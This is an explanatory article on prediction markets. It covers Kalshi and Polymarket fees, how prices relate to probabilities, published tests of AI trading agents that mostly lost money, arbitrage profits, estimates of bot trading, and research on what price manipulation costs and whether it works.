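# AI Traders in Prediction Markets: Manipulation, Private Information, Regulation and Bets on AI Milestones

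## Event contracts and what their prices mean

An event contract is a financial contract that pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event occurs and nothing if it does not. The event might be an election result, a football score, an inflation figure or the release date of an AI model. These contracts trade on prediction markets, so called because people read the prices as forecasts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) gives the standard example: if a contract paying $1 trades at $0.60, traders appear to put the chance of the event at 60%.

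US exchanges have listed event contracts since the 1990s, at first on measures such as insured property losses and bankruptcy counts. Between 2006 and 2020, exchanges registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, listed about five new event contracts a year. They listed 131 in 2021 and roughly 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

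Software now trades alongside people on prediction markets. Some of it follows fixed instructions, while AI traders use AI models to estimate how likely an event is and place trades without a person approving each one. They might make prices more accurate or distort them, and some contracts are about AI progress itself. Knowing how prices form helps in judging both issues.

### From purchase to settlement

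Every contract has two sides. "Yes" pays $1 if the event occurs, and "No" pays $1 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the pair is worth $1, and a Yes price of $0.30 implies a No price of $0.70.

Participants usually trade directly with each other, and each puts up the full amount they could lose, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026) explains. If one person pays $0.30 for Yes and another pays $0.70 for No, the winner collects the combined $1.

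Buyers and sellers meet in an order book, a list of standing offers. The bid is the highest price any buyer is offering, the ask is the lowest price any seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. A trader who pays the ask to get the contract immediately is a taker, and one who posts a price and waits for someone to accept it is a maker. Professional market makers post bids and asks at the same time and try to earn the spread while keeping their holdings balanced. In 2024 Kalshi, the largest US venue, set out a program that rewards these firms for meeting conditions on liquidity, which is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price far.

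The buyer of a Yes contract can sell it at the current bid at any time before the outcome is known. Otherwise the buyer waits for settlement, when the exchange consults the source that the contract names as deciding the outcome and pays the winning side. (People do sometimes dispute that decision, or try to influence it.)

The exchange also takes a fee. InGame (2026), a site that compares prediction-market venues and last checked their fees on September 1, gives Kalshi's standard charge to takers as:

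fee per contract = 0.07 × P × (1 − P)

where P is the price in dollars. The formula looks odd until one sees where it comes from. A buyer at price P stands to gain 1 − P, and the price implies a probability P of gaining it, so the fee is 7% of what Kalshi, in a filing with the CFTC, calls the expected earnings. It peaks at 1.75 cents for a $0.50 contract and shrinks toward zero at either extreme. Some markets also charge makers, according to Kalshi's *Fees*, but only when their orders actually trade. InGame puts the usual maker rate at a quarter of the taker rate. Kalshi charges nothing at settlement.

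### One trade, worked through

Suppose a Yes contract costs $0.30 and a buyer believes the event has a 40% chance. The expected payout is 0.40 × $1, or $0.40, so the expected profit is $0.10 before costs. Kalshi's fee at that price is 0.07 × 0.30 × 0.70, or 1.47 cents, which leaves about 8.5 cents.

That assumes the buyer can get the contract for $0.30, but the price on the screen is often the last trade or the midpoint of the spread. InGame estimates that the spread is typically 1 or 2 cents on busy markets. With a bid of $0.29 and an ask of $0.31, a taker pays $0.31 plus a fee of 1.5 cents, and the expected profit falls to 7.5 cents. Spreads of 5 to 10 cents are common on thinly traded markets. With a bid of $0.25 and an ask of $0.35, the expected profit falls to 3.4 cents, so the buyer loses about two thirds of the apparent advantage.

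Selling before settlement costs more because the trader pays a second fee. Suppose the buyer paid $0.31, other traders also come to estimate the probability at 40%, and the bid rises to $0.39. Selling at that price incurs a second fee of about 1.7 cents and leaves a profit of roughly 4.8 cents after both fees. Waiting for settlement would earn 7.5 cents on average, with a 60% chance of losing the whole stake.

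Rounding also raises the fee per contract on small orders. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* describes how the exchange keeps ordinary customers' balances in whole cents. A single contract at $0.30 therefore incurs a 2-cent fee, while a hundred bought together incur $1.47.

A patient buyer could instead post a bid at $0.29 and save on both the price and the fee. In *Maker/Taker Math on Kalshi*, the blogger whirligigbear weighs this saving against the risk of adverse selection. A waiting order is most likely to trade when somebody better informed wants the other side. This is especially risky for slow traders when news breaks.

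### Why a price approximates a probability

The argument for reading a price as a probability rests on traders' incentives. If a contract trades at $0.30 and well-informed traders think the chance is 40%, they profit on average by buying, and their buying pushes the price up until it is near $0.40. If they think the chance is 20%, they buy No and push the price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. This is not quite the average of everyone's opinion, because a rich trader with a mistaken view counts for more than a poor one with a good view.

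Trading costs make the result approximate. In the busy market above, the bid is $0.29 and the ask is $0.31. After the fee, buying Yes pays only for someone who puts the chance of the event above 32.5%. Buying No costs $0.71 plus a fee, so it pays only for someone who puts that chance below about 27.6%. A taker whose estimate falls between those two figures has no reason to trade. In the quiet market, with its 10-cent spread, the range runs from about 24% to 37%. Makers can trade inside this range, and competition among them narrows it, but a quoted price of 30% on a quiet market is still much less precise than it looks.

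Attitudes to risk also affect prices. A trader who is confident that an event has a 40% chance will still lose more often than not by betting on it, and may stake too little to correct the price. Hedgers may knowingly pay more than a contract is worth on average because it pays out when they need the money. Some hedging does take place, though it is a small part of all trading. *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months* (Chernikova, 2026) describes an environmental hedge fund that used a Kalshi contract tied to California's carbon allowance auction. The broker who arranged the trade said that all his firm's trades on Kalshi so far had been genuine hedges. Tying up money until settlement also has a cost, which is highest for long-dated contracts.

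Contracts on unlikely events can stay overpriced. Suppose a contract on an event with a 1% chance trades at $0.03. To bet against it, a trader must put up $0.97 to gain 2 cents on average, less a fee of about 0.2 cents. That is an average return of under 2%, with a small chance of losing the whole stake. Many people like cheap bets with large payoffs, and few will bother to take the other side for that return.

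Studies of actual trading find a similar pattern. They usually test calibration, meaning that about 30% of contracts priced at $0.30 should pay out. *Makers and Takers*, a 2025 working paper on Kalshi by Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan, found that prices were informative and became more accurate as markets approached their close. But cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones somewhat more often. Professionals appear to exploit this. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Chernikova that one group of institutions trades against small traders' biases, such as overpricing longshots.

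Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang compared several venues during the last weeks of the 2024 US election campaign. They found that about 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's pointed to the right outcome, and that prices for the same event differed between exchanges. The percentages are a crude measure of accuracy, because even perfectly calibrated markets that give events a 60% chance will point to the wrong outcome 40% of the time. The price differences are stronger evidence of error, because two different prices for one event cannot both be its probability. Both studies cover a smaller and rather different market from that of late 2026, so they are better evidence of the general pattern of errors than of their present size.

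### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi is a designated contract market, an exchange that is registered with the CFTC and must police trading on its own platform. It knows who its customers are. In June 2026 it announced that users would have to verify their employer before trading in certain markets, as Law360's *Kalshi To Start Requiring Employer Info For Certain Markets* reported.

Polymarket operates two venues. Its global platform is offshore, closed to US users, and runs on Polygon, a public blockchain. Customers there trade from wallets, which are accounts identified by a string of characters, and pay in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. Its US venue is a separate, CFTC-registered exchange that Polymarket acquired when it was called QCEX. The two have different rules, customers and fees, so a statement about "Polymarket" may be true of only one of them.

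| | Kalshi | Polymarket US | Polymarket global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | CFTC-registered exchange | CFTC-registered exchange | Offshore platform, closed to US users |
| Customers | Identified | Identified | Pseudonymous wallets |
| Who can trace an account's trades | The exchange and the regulator | The exchange and the regulator | Anyone, by wallet address |
| Taker fee on a $0.30 contract | 1.47 cents | 1.05 cents | About 0.6 to 1.5 cents by category; none on geopolitics |

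The difference in what outsiders can see is important for catching misconduct. On the global platform, anybody can follow a wallet's whole trading history on the public ledger, but its owner may be unknown and may control many other wallets. On Kalshi, the public sees trades without names, but the exchange can connect each one to a person. US regulation is moving further toward identifying traders. *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File* (Gayed, 2026) describes a rule of November 23, 2026 that gives registered exchanges twelve months to start filing traders' names, addresses, occupations and employers with the CFTC.

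The separation between users of the two Polymarkets may be incomplete. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood's Q3 Earnings*, cited an October report that the CFTC had reopened an investigation into US users' access to Polymarket.

### The size of the market

Gouker put Kalshi's volume in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion, of which about $68 billion involved parlays. A parlay bundles several outcomes into one contract that pays only if all of them occur. The total fits the monthly counts. In *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*, Tupikova (2026) reports that Kalshi took 74.5% of the sector's $50.6 billion volume in July, or about $38 billion. Kalshi's September volume works out at about $61 billion from the figures that Gayed takes from the data site DeFi Rate, which leaves about $43 billion for August.

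Volume was far higher in October, when US venues traded $120.7 billion by the same site's count. Kalshi accounted for $98.2 billion of that and Polymarket US for $14.8 billion. Kalshi's October volume was more than two thirds of its total for the previous quarter. Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026) reports a similar total of $123.6 billion from the crypto arm of the venture capital firm a16z.

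These are face values, and they greatly overstate the money at stake. A contract that someone buys for 1 cent adds a dollar to volume. The distortion is worst in parlays, whose odds are often very long. Predicted's *How big is Kalshi's combo parlay market really* found that $14.0 billion of parlay volume up to mid-2026 represented $1.42 billion in cash. Kalshi recorded $3.01 billion of trading on one Saturday in September. Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday*, reported that long-shot parlays made up 38% of that volume on stakes of $4.1 million, or less than half a cent for each dollar of volume. Growth in the headline figures therefore partly reflects a change in what people buy.

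Most of what they buy is sports contracts. Sports contracts and parlays made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, and finance and economics less than 1%, according to data that Chernikova cites. Parlays belong in the count because, as SGI Europe found, Kalshi's "Exotics" category consists of parlays dominated by sports. The proportion varies by platform. At Robinhood, a brokerage whose customers trade event contracts through its app, non-sports contracts were about 30% of third-quarter trading, up from 15% the quarter before.

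Contracts on politics, weather, science and AI make up the rest. Even a small share of October's volume is a lot of money, but it is divided among many separate questions. Each question has its own order book, so the billions traded on football do not tighten the spread on a question about an AI model's release date.

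## How AI agents trade event contracts, and with what results

People call almost any trading software a "bot" or an "agent", but the programs differ in how much they decide. A rule-based bot follows fixed instructions. For example, a market maker's bot might post a bid 1 cent below its estimate of a contract's value and an ask 1 cent above it, and cancel both whenever a team scores. Kalshi recruits outside market makers from quantitative trading firms and hedge funds, according to *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026). Such firms rely heavily on rule-based bots.

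Some brokerages now let an AI model write a customer's trading rules. In September 2026 Public, a New York investing app, launched agents that can trade Kalshi's event contracts. A customer describes a strategy in ordinary language, such as selling a stock when the odds of a Federal Reserve rate rise pass 70%, and the AI model turns the request into fixed rules. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that the customer sees these rules as a visual plan and must approve them before they run. After that the agent cannot trade outside the approved conditions, so misreading a news story will not lead it into a new trade, though a badly chosen rule still can.

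An AI trader evaluates the evidence afresh each time and chooses the contract, the side and the amount, rather than following an approved rule. In published tests, AI traders have mostly lost money. The best-documented profits that appear to be automated come from arbitrage, which requires speed and arithmetic but no forecast of the event.

### One cycle of an AI trader

A language model only produces text, so an AI trader also needs ordinary software to fetch prices, send orders and keep records. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in detail in *Prediction Arena*. They gave six AI models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, and each model went through a cycle every 15 to 45 minutes.

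At the start of each cycle, ordinary code downloads the current bids, asks and settlement rules, credits the account for any settled contracts, and writes the model a summary of its cash, open positions and recent gains and losses. The model can then search the web and read notes it saved in earlier cycles.

Suppose the model is considering a contract on whether tomorrow's high temperature in New York will pass a certain level. The bid is $0.29 and the ask is $0.31. After reading several weather forecasts, the model estimates the chance at 40%. Its instructions require it to check which side wins under which conditions, because a correct forecast doesn't help if the model buys the wrong side. As in the earlier worked trade at these prices, the expected profit after the spread and the fee is 7.5 cents per contract, so the trade looks worth making.

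The remaining question is how much to buy. Prediction Arena left this to the model, up to a limit of 15% of the account in any one market. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, use a formula in their own AI trader, Raven-Agent:

stake = ¼ × (p − q) / (1 − q) × W

Here p is the estimated probability, q is the price and W is the money in the account. With p at 0.40 and q at 0.31, the fraction (p − q)/(1 − q) is 13%. A quarter of that is 3.3%, or $326 from a $10,000 account. The full 13% is the bet given by the Kelly criterion, which makes money grow fastest in the long run if the probability is right. Raven-Agent bets only a quarter of it because the probability is an estimate, and an overconfident trader who bets the full amount can lose a lot quickly. The program also favours contracts that settle soon. At the same price and probability, a contract that settles in 10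 days ranks six times as high as one that settles in 60.

Ordinary code then checks the order before sending it. Prediction Arena's code rejected orders that the account could not afford or that broke the 15% limit. Raven-Agent's code also limits the total amount at risk and the amount at risk on any one event, closes positions that have lost too much, and stops opening new ones after a large fall in the account's value. Wang and colleagues argue that such limits belong in code because Prediction Arena's models often did not follow the risk advice in their instructions.

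Finally, the model can save notes on what it learned or which dates to watch. It has no memory between cycles, so without these notes and the account summary it would start each cycle with no record of earlier ones.

### Prediction Arena

The six models started on Kalshi on January 12, 2026 with $10,000 each, and the test ran for 57 days. They could trade 29 series of contracts on subjects ranging from inflation and Bitcoin to the Oscars and the weather. From February 9 they also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts.

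| Model (developer) | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Settled Kalshi positions that won | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | 361 | −16.0% | 30.9% | 95 | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint (xAI) | 424 | −20.0% | 51.9% | 18 | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 452 | −20.5% | 48.0% | 127 | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 886 | −25.9% | 41.0% | 86 | −2.68% |
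| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 664 | −30.5% | 28.8% | 155 | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 129 | −30.8% | 15.4% | 0 | 0.00% |

Every model lost money on Kalshi, partly because of trading costs. The models could only accept prices already on offer, so they paid the spread and the taker's fee each time. Buying a contract at $0.51 and selling it at $0.49 loses 2 cents on the spread and about 3.5 cents in fees, or 11% of the purchase price, even if the quotes haven't changed. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement, and most models lost money on average on those early exits.

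Poor forecasts also contributed, but the win rates in the table don't measure forecast quality well because they leave out the price paid for each contract. A trader who buys at $0.20 makes money if 31% of the contracts win, while one who buys at $0.60 loses money even if half of them do. GLM-4.7 won fewer than a third of its settled positions and still finished first. Its largest win was $18 and its largest loss was $368.

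Position sizing was a third problem. The Grok 4.20 checkpoint was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 straight days of correct predictions about the weather and financial markets. Five days later it lost 9% of its account in a single session, when several related positions settled against it. The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so it did little to stop the model from betting on the same mistaken view in several markets. The same model had made 10.9% in an earlier 23-day run on Kalshi. A 10.9% gain followed by a 20% loss suggests that one run per model is too few to rank the models with any confidence.

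The test was also narrower than it appears. It covered 29 series, but between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were in weather, mainly because daily temperature contracts settle so often. Zhang and colleagues describe the Kalshi half as largely a weather-forecasting benchmark. A single cold spell can decide many such contracts, and all six models traded through the same winter, so the 700 settled positions amount to far fewer than 700 independent tests. It is also hard for a general-purpose model with a search tool to find an advantage in weather markets, since anyone can read the same public forecasts.

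Zhang and colleagues report an average loss of 1.1% on Polymarket and 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, February 9 to March 9, but the Kalshi figure appears to cover twice that time. It exactly matches what the five models that traded on Polymarket lost on Kalshi over the full 57 days. The Polymarket figure includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which never placed a trade there. Without it, the average loss is 1.4%. A fairer figure for Kalshi is about 12%, the share of its remaining value that the average account lost from February 15 to March 9.

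A large gap still remains, and its cause cannot be determined from the experiment. Perhaps the models did better when they could choose their own contracts, or perhaps Polymarket's prices were easier to beat. They also traded less on Polymarket, at about a third of their average daily rate on Kalshi, which may have limited their losses by putting less money at risk, whatever the quality of their judgement.

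The study also does not compare the models with people or simple trading rules on the same 29 series, so a loss of 20% might reflect bad judgement or just the ordinary cost of trading that often in those markets.

The experiment also did not measure how AI traders affect prices. Zhang and colleagues judged that their agents were too small relative to the market to move prices. But they also report that the exchange frequently rejected orders because nobody was offering contracts at the chosen price, so some of these markets must have been thin. Even if they are right about their own agents, six accounts of $10,000 cannot show what would happen if thousands of AI traders read the same forecasts and placed the same orders.

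### Smaller tests and newer models

Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed recorded Kalshi order books from January 2026 so that different programs could trade the same markets. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, lost 2.77%. A rule-based strategy gained 1.67% by buying when a price fell unusually far below its recent average and selling when it rose unusually far above. It mostly posted its own offers and so paid the lower maker's fee. The test covered only four events, and one, on the price of Bitcoin, supplied 96% of the strategy's profit.

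Arora and Malpani also ran a program that traded at random. It lost 0.13%, much less than the AI model, but it traded only 83 contracts to the model's 2,077. The random program lost about 6 cents per contract and the model about 5 cents. The model's main problem was that it traded so much without an advantage.

AI models have also lost money in a test that left out trading costs, so high costs cannot be the whole explanation. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide imaginary money among ten Polymarket questions over 50 trading days in autumn 2025, using live prices but charging no fees or spreads. Only four models made money. Results ranged from a loss of 57.6% to a gain of 20.5%, and the median model lost 22.4%. All 21 made money in a parallel test on US stocks.

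The models got something useful from fresh news. When Yu and colleagues recalculated the returns with each decision delayed by several days, performance on Polymarket fell by about 2%. Models that ranked higher on a popular leaderboard of general ability tended to do slightly worse on Polymarket, but this finding deserves little weight because all 21 models bet on the same ten questions, and a few surprising outcomes could have reordered the whole ranking.

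Wang and colleagues, who also review earlier tests, conclude that good forecasts often fail to produce profits. To try to isolate the effect of trading rules, they replayed a set of past decisions from Raven-Agent's live trading on Polymarket under different rules, keeping the forecast probabilities unchanged. Betting $10 on every contract that looked underpriced lost 10.7%. A formula that bet more on contracts that looked more underpriced lost 55.5%, because those that looked most underpriced were often the ones the model had misjudged most. The full system, which rejected doubtful trades before applying the formula, gained 15.9%.

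This is promising, but the gain was only $131 over 42 trades. The underlying forecasts had a Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, of 0.329, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time. Careful selection of trades may have made up for the poor forecasts, or the selected trades may have been lucky. Raven-Agent had made $53.92 across 20 predictions on its live account.

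No model named in these tests was released after March 2026. Prediction Arena included four models that were new at the time, but only for three days of simulated trading that filled every order, whether or not a real trader would have accepted it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on Kalshi with five trades. On Polymarket, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. All of these figures could easily be due to luck, because the trading lasted only three days.

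The losses are weak evidence about the AI traders of late 2026, because AI models have improved a great deal since and anyone with a profitable AI trader has good reason not to publish how it works. But a trader profits only if its forecasts are more accurate than the price by enough to cover costs. If many traders adopt better models at the same time, prices may become more accurate too, leaving little profit for any one of them.

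### Profits from arbitrage

Arbitrage avoids this problem because the trader does not need to forecast anything. For example, an election may have two candidates, exactly one of whom must win, and a separate contract on each. If Yes costs $0.46 on one and $0.50 on the other, a trader can buy both for $0.96 and collect $1 whoever wins, for a profit of $40 on a thousand pairs. If the two Yes prices add up to more than $1, the trader buys No on both instead.

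The second price may move after the first order goes through, leaving the trader with an ordinary bet. Fees also reduce the profit on the two contracts in this example. At Kalshi's current taker rates, they would total about 3.5 cents, leaving only half a cent per pair.

In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) searched 86 million Polymarket orders for arbitrage trades. They studied markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025, when the exchange charged no fee per trade, and estimated that traders had made about $40 million from arbitrage. Roughly $29 million came from questions with several possible outcomes, where the prices did not add up correctly. Another $10.6 million came from buying or selling both Yes and No on a single outcome. Trades that linked two differently worded markets, such as who would win an election and by how much,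 made only about $95,000.

The most profitable account made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the largest accounts as showing "bot-like behaviour" because the accounts traded so often, but did not establish what was running them. Two of the ten most profitable accounts made only about 200 transactions each, which a person could manage.

The $40 million is probably much too high an estimate of risk-free profit. Saguillo and colleagues counted purchases up to about an hour apart as a single arbitrage. Someone who bought Yes, waited half an hour for the price to rise and then bought No would qualify, even though they could have lost money until the second purchase. The researchers also counted trades that didn't cover unlikely outcomes, which made a profit likely but not certain.

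Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, applied a stricter test to the same period and found only $291,424. They excluded trades in Yes and No on a single outcome because Polymarket shows both from one order book. An offer to sell Yes at $0.46 is also an offer to buy No at $0.54, so the two cannot both be cheap at once. They counted other trades only if the trader bought the complete set of contracts within ten minutes or used a Polymarket conversion tool.

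The tool is useful because it frees money before settlement. In a race between three candidates, A, B and C, someone who holds No on A and No on B will receive at least $1, since A and B cannot both win, and a second dollar if C wins. Those two contracts are worth the same as $1 in cash plus a Yes contract on C, and Polymarket will swap one for the other immediately. If the two No contracts cost $1.15 in total and Yes on C sells for $0.18, the trader makes 3 cents and can use the money again.

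Conversions produced 97% of the $1.12 million in profit that Gebele and colleagues found across all the years they studied, and a few accounts took most of it. The typical profit per conversion was about $1 up to July 2024, about $0.20 in late 2024 and 2025, and $0.08 by early 2026. This decline seems to reflect growing competition, although changes in the mix of markets may have contributed.

Speed matters for many of these trades. In order-book data from April and May 2026, a typical short-lived price gap closed in about 16 seconds. A model that checks the market every 15 minutes would miss nearly all of these short-lived gaps, and a rule-based bot that runs the same calculations continuously would catch more of them. However, more than half of all gaps stayed open for at least 50 minutes. Nearly all gaps were of a kind the conversion tool cannot handle, so traders had to tie up money until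 settlement to profit from them.

An AI model may be more useful for finding related contracts. Saguillo and colleagues asked one to check 46,360 pairs of markets on the 2024 US election for logical links. It marked 1,576 pairs as dependent, but only 13 met the definition of an arbitrage pair after further checks. Despite the many false alarms, the model narrowed the search to a number of pairs that people could feasibly read, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes. A bot could then watch the prices of the remaining pairs.

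### How much trading is automated

Nobody has published a sound estimate of the automated share of trading, let alone the share that involves AI models. The most widely repeated figure comes from a Bloomberg analysis of Polymarket, which found that bots accounted for 5% of wallets and 75% of volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. Polymarket does not label automated accounts, so any such count depends on how the analyst identifies bots.

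Estimates of how much trading is automated differ considerably by method. *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, by 0xinsider, a company that analyses Polymarket wallets, attributes $16.6 billion of volume to bots (46%) and $19.6 billion to people, counting only wallets that had traded in at least ten markets. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, examined when each wallet traded and the gaps between its trades, and found that a very small number of wallets did most of the trading.

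Bots seem to be common among the biggest winners too. *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026), a report from the crypto investor IOSG Ventures, cites a review that classed 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets as bots. The report adds that AI has not yet taken over. A list of winners is weak evidence of how the average bot performs, since it leaves out bots that lost money.

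All these percentages rely on trading volume, which is an unreliable measure. Someone with several Polymarket wallets can trade between them to make a market look busy, a practice known as wash trading. Columbia researchers estimated that fictitious trades made up 45% of sports trading and 17% of election trading on the platform, according to Fortune (2025). Software can generate such trades cheaply, so a high automated share of volume may partly reflect wash trading.

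The closest thing to an independent figure for Kalshi concerns heavy traders. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups users of Kalshi's election markets by how often they trade. The 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 78.7% of volume. As a group, they earned 1.5% after fees on the money they traded, while people who traded only once lost 55.9%. Many of the heavy traders almost certainly use software, but the study does not identify bots. It also covers only elections, a small part of Kalshi's business.

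Counting trades would probably miss many AI traders. Prediction Arena's models made between 129 and 886 Kalshi trades in 57 days, which would place them among the 5.1% of users with 101 to 5,000 trades. The typical Polymarket user is not so far behind, with 46 trades in six weeks of mid-2026, according to the Pew Research Center. Bitquery's approach might detect an AI trader that trades around the clock, but nobody can tell from an account's trading hours whether an AI model or a fixed rule is choosing the trades.

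## Moving a price with trades or false information

Price manipulation is trading, or spreading false information, to move a price away from what the evidence supports. Buying a contract for more than it is worth loses money on average, so a manipulator needs some other way to gain.

One way to profit from moving a price is to sell to people who follow it. A trader buys until the price jumps, others take the jump as a sign of news and buy too, and the trader sells to them at the higher price.

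A manipulator may also hold a larger position in a linked market. Suppose many of Public's customers told their agents to sell a stock once Kalshi's odds of a Federal Reserve rate rise passed 70%. Someone betting against the stock could then gain by pushing those odds from 68% to 71%, even if they lost money on the Kalshi trades.

Other manipulators want to influence people who read the price as news. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) cites historical research on politicians who bet on themselves to make their chances look better. The gain from influence can be much larger than the trading loss. In his Overcoming Bias post *Rah Price Manipulators*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the writer Matthew Yglesias, who argues that it could make sense for polluters to lose money in climate markets if a misleading price weakened support for clean energy laws. Hanson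 disagrees, for reasons that depend on who ends up with the manipulator's money.

### What it costs to move a price

The cost is easiest to calculate for an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone who accepts it. Hanson devised a widely used pricing formula for such programs, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which he set out in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). The program keeps track of a single quantity:

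C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Y and N are the numbers of Yes and No contracts the program has sold so far, and b is a number the operator chooses. A trader pays whatever amount the purchase adds to C. The price of the next small piece of a Yes contract is

price of Yes = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

A larger b means more liquidity, because each contract sold then moves the price less.

Suppose b is 1,000 and the program has sold nothing, so the price is $0.50. To raise it to $0.70, a manipulator must buy Yes contracts until e^(Y/b) is 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, times e^(N/b). That takes 1,000 × ln(2.33), or about 847 contracts. C rises from $693 to $1,204, so the contracts cost about $511, or 60 cents each on average. If the true chance of Yes is 50%, the expected payout is about $424 and the expected loss is about $87. The manipulator gains about $336 if the outcome is Yes and loses about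 $511 if it is No.

All these amounts are proportional to b. With b at 100, the same move costs $51, and the trader loses less than $9 on average. The operator risks a loss to provide this liquidity. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), the program can lose at most b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, which is $693 for a Yes-or-No question with b at 1,000.

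A second trader who knows that the true chance is 50% can buy 847 No contracts for $336, which brings the price back to $0.50. Those contracts also pay $424 on average, so the second trader expects to gain the $87 that the manipulator expects to lose. A manipulator who wants to keep the price at $0.70 has to buy again after each correction and expects to lose another $87 each time.

But the loss depends on how other traders respond. If nobody else trades, the manipulator can sell all 847 contracts back to the program for $511 and lose nothing, apart from any fees. If other traders follow the rise and push the price up to $0.80, the manipulator can sell for about $611 and make $100.

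Kalshi and Polymarket use order books rather than a pricing formula, so the cost of pushing up a price depends on the offers available at the time. If sellers are offering 50 Yes contracts at every cent from $0.51 to $0.70, buying them all costs $605. If they are offering five at each price, it costs $60.50. Sellers who see someone buying heavily may withdraw their offers, which makes the push cheaper, or add new ones, which makes it more expensive. Selling the contracts afterwards is also harder than with an automated market maker, because someone who has just bought every offer up to $0.70 may find that the best bid is still $0.49.

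Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured order books in 600 Polymarket markets between February and April 2026. Relative to price, spreads were more than three times as wide on contracts trading below $0.10 as on those near $0.50. The typical market had the equivalent of about 32 equally active makers, so one firm's withdrawal would not usually empty the book. Dubach also cites a study of Polymarket's 2024 presidential election market by Tsang and Yang, who found that a given trade moved the price roughly a tenth as much once the market had matured. A manipulator can therefore move the price much further with the same money in a new or obscure market.

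### The argument that manipulators improve accuracy

Hanson and Oprea's *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (2009) argues that the prospect of manipulation can make prices more accurate. In their model, some traders have information about the event, others trade for unrelated reasons, and nobody can tell from an order which kind of trader sent it. The model also includes a manipulator with a target price, whose loss is proportional to the square of the price's distance from that target, so missing by two points is four times as bad as missing by one.

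They derive two results. First, if the other traders know how far manipulators push the price up on average, they discount for it, and the average push has no effect. Second, manipulation can make the price more accurate on average. The other traders don't know this particular manipulator's target, so the manipulator's trades look like random noise to them. People with good information profit from noise, as the second trader did in the example above, and larger profits lead more people to become informed.

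In his blog post, Hanson accepts that a manipulator's purchase raises the price if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. His claim is about the average over all the things a manipulator might want and all the information traders might have. That average doesn't help a voter who sees one distorted price the day before an election.

The argument also depends on several conditions. Other traders must suspect that manipulators are present. Some of them must be able to find out the truth for less than they would earn by trading on it, which is doubtful in a small market. With b at 100, correcting the whole 20-point error earns less than $9 on average. They also need enough money and must be willing to risk it. A 2004 version of the paper, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, assumes risk-neutral traders, who take any bet with a positive expected gain. In the example, the second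 trader must risk $336, with an even chance of losing all of it, to gain $87 on average. Many people would refuse or correct only part of the error.

Hanson calls the result a reasonable presumption rather than a guarantee, and cites laboratory experiments that support it. But in other experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found that single-minded, well-funded manipulators could destroy a laboratory market's ability to produce informative prices and mislead people who used those prices to make forecasts.

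### A field experiment on 817 markets

Laboratory markets are small, and in historical cases nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulator. Rasooly and Rozzi dealt with both problems by manipulating real markets at random. They used Manifold, a site where people traded in mana, a currency they could not convert to dollars but could donate to charity at 100 mana to the dollar. In each of 817 markets between December 2023 and April 2024, they bought Yes until the price rose 5 percentage points, bought No until it fell 5 points, or did nothing, with equal probability.

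This opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. If other traders had fully reversed the bets' effect on prices, the gap would have closed. It was 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. By then 46 markets had settled, and among the rest the gap was 5.9 points.

Under Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect may have lasted because traders treated the price as evidence. If traders hold fixed opinions, a false rise attracts people who think the price is too high. But if they learn from the price, some raise their own estimates and see less reason to trade against it. In one simulation with 11 traders of fixed and widely differing opinions, the price recovered only about 40% of the way. When the simulated traders adopted the market price as their own estimate, the price did not recover at all.

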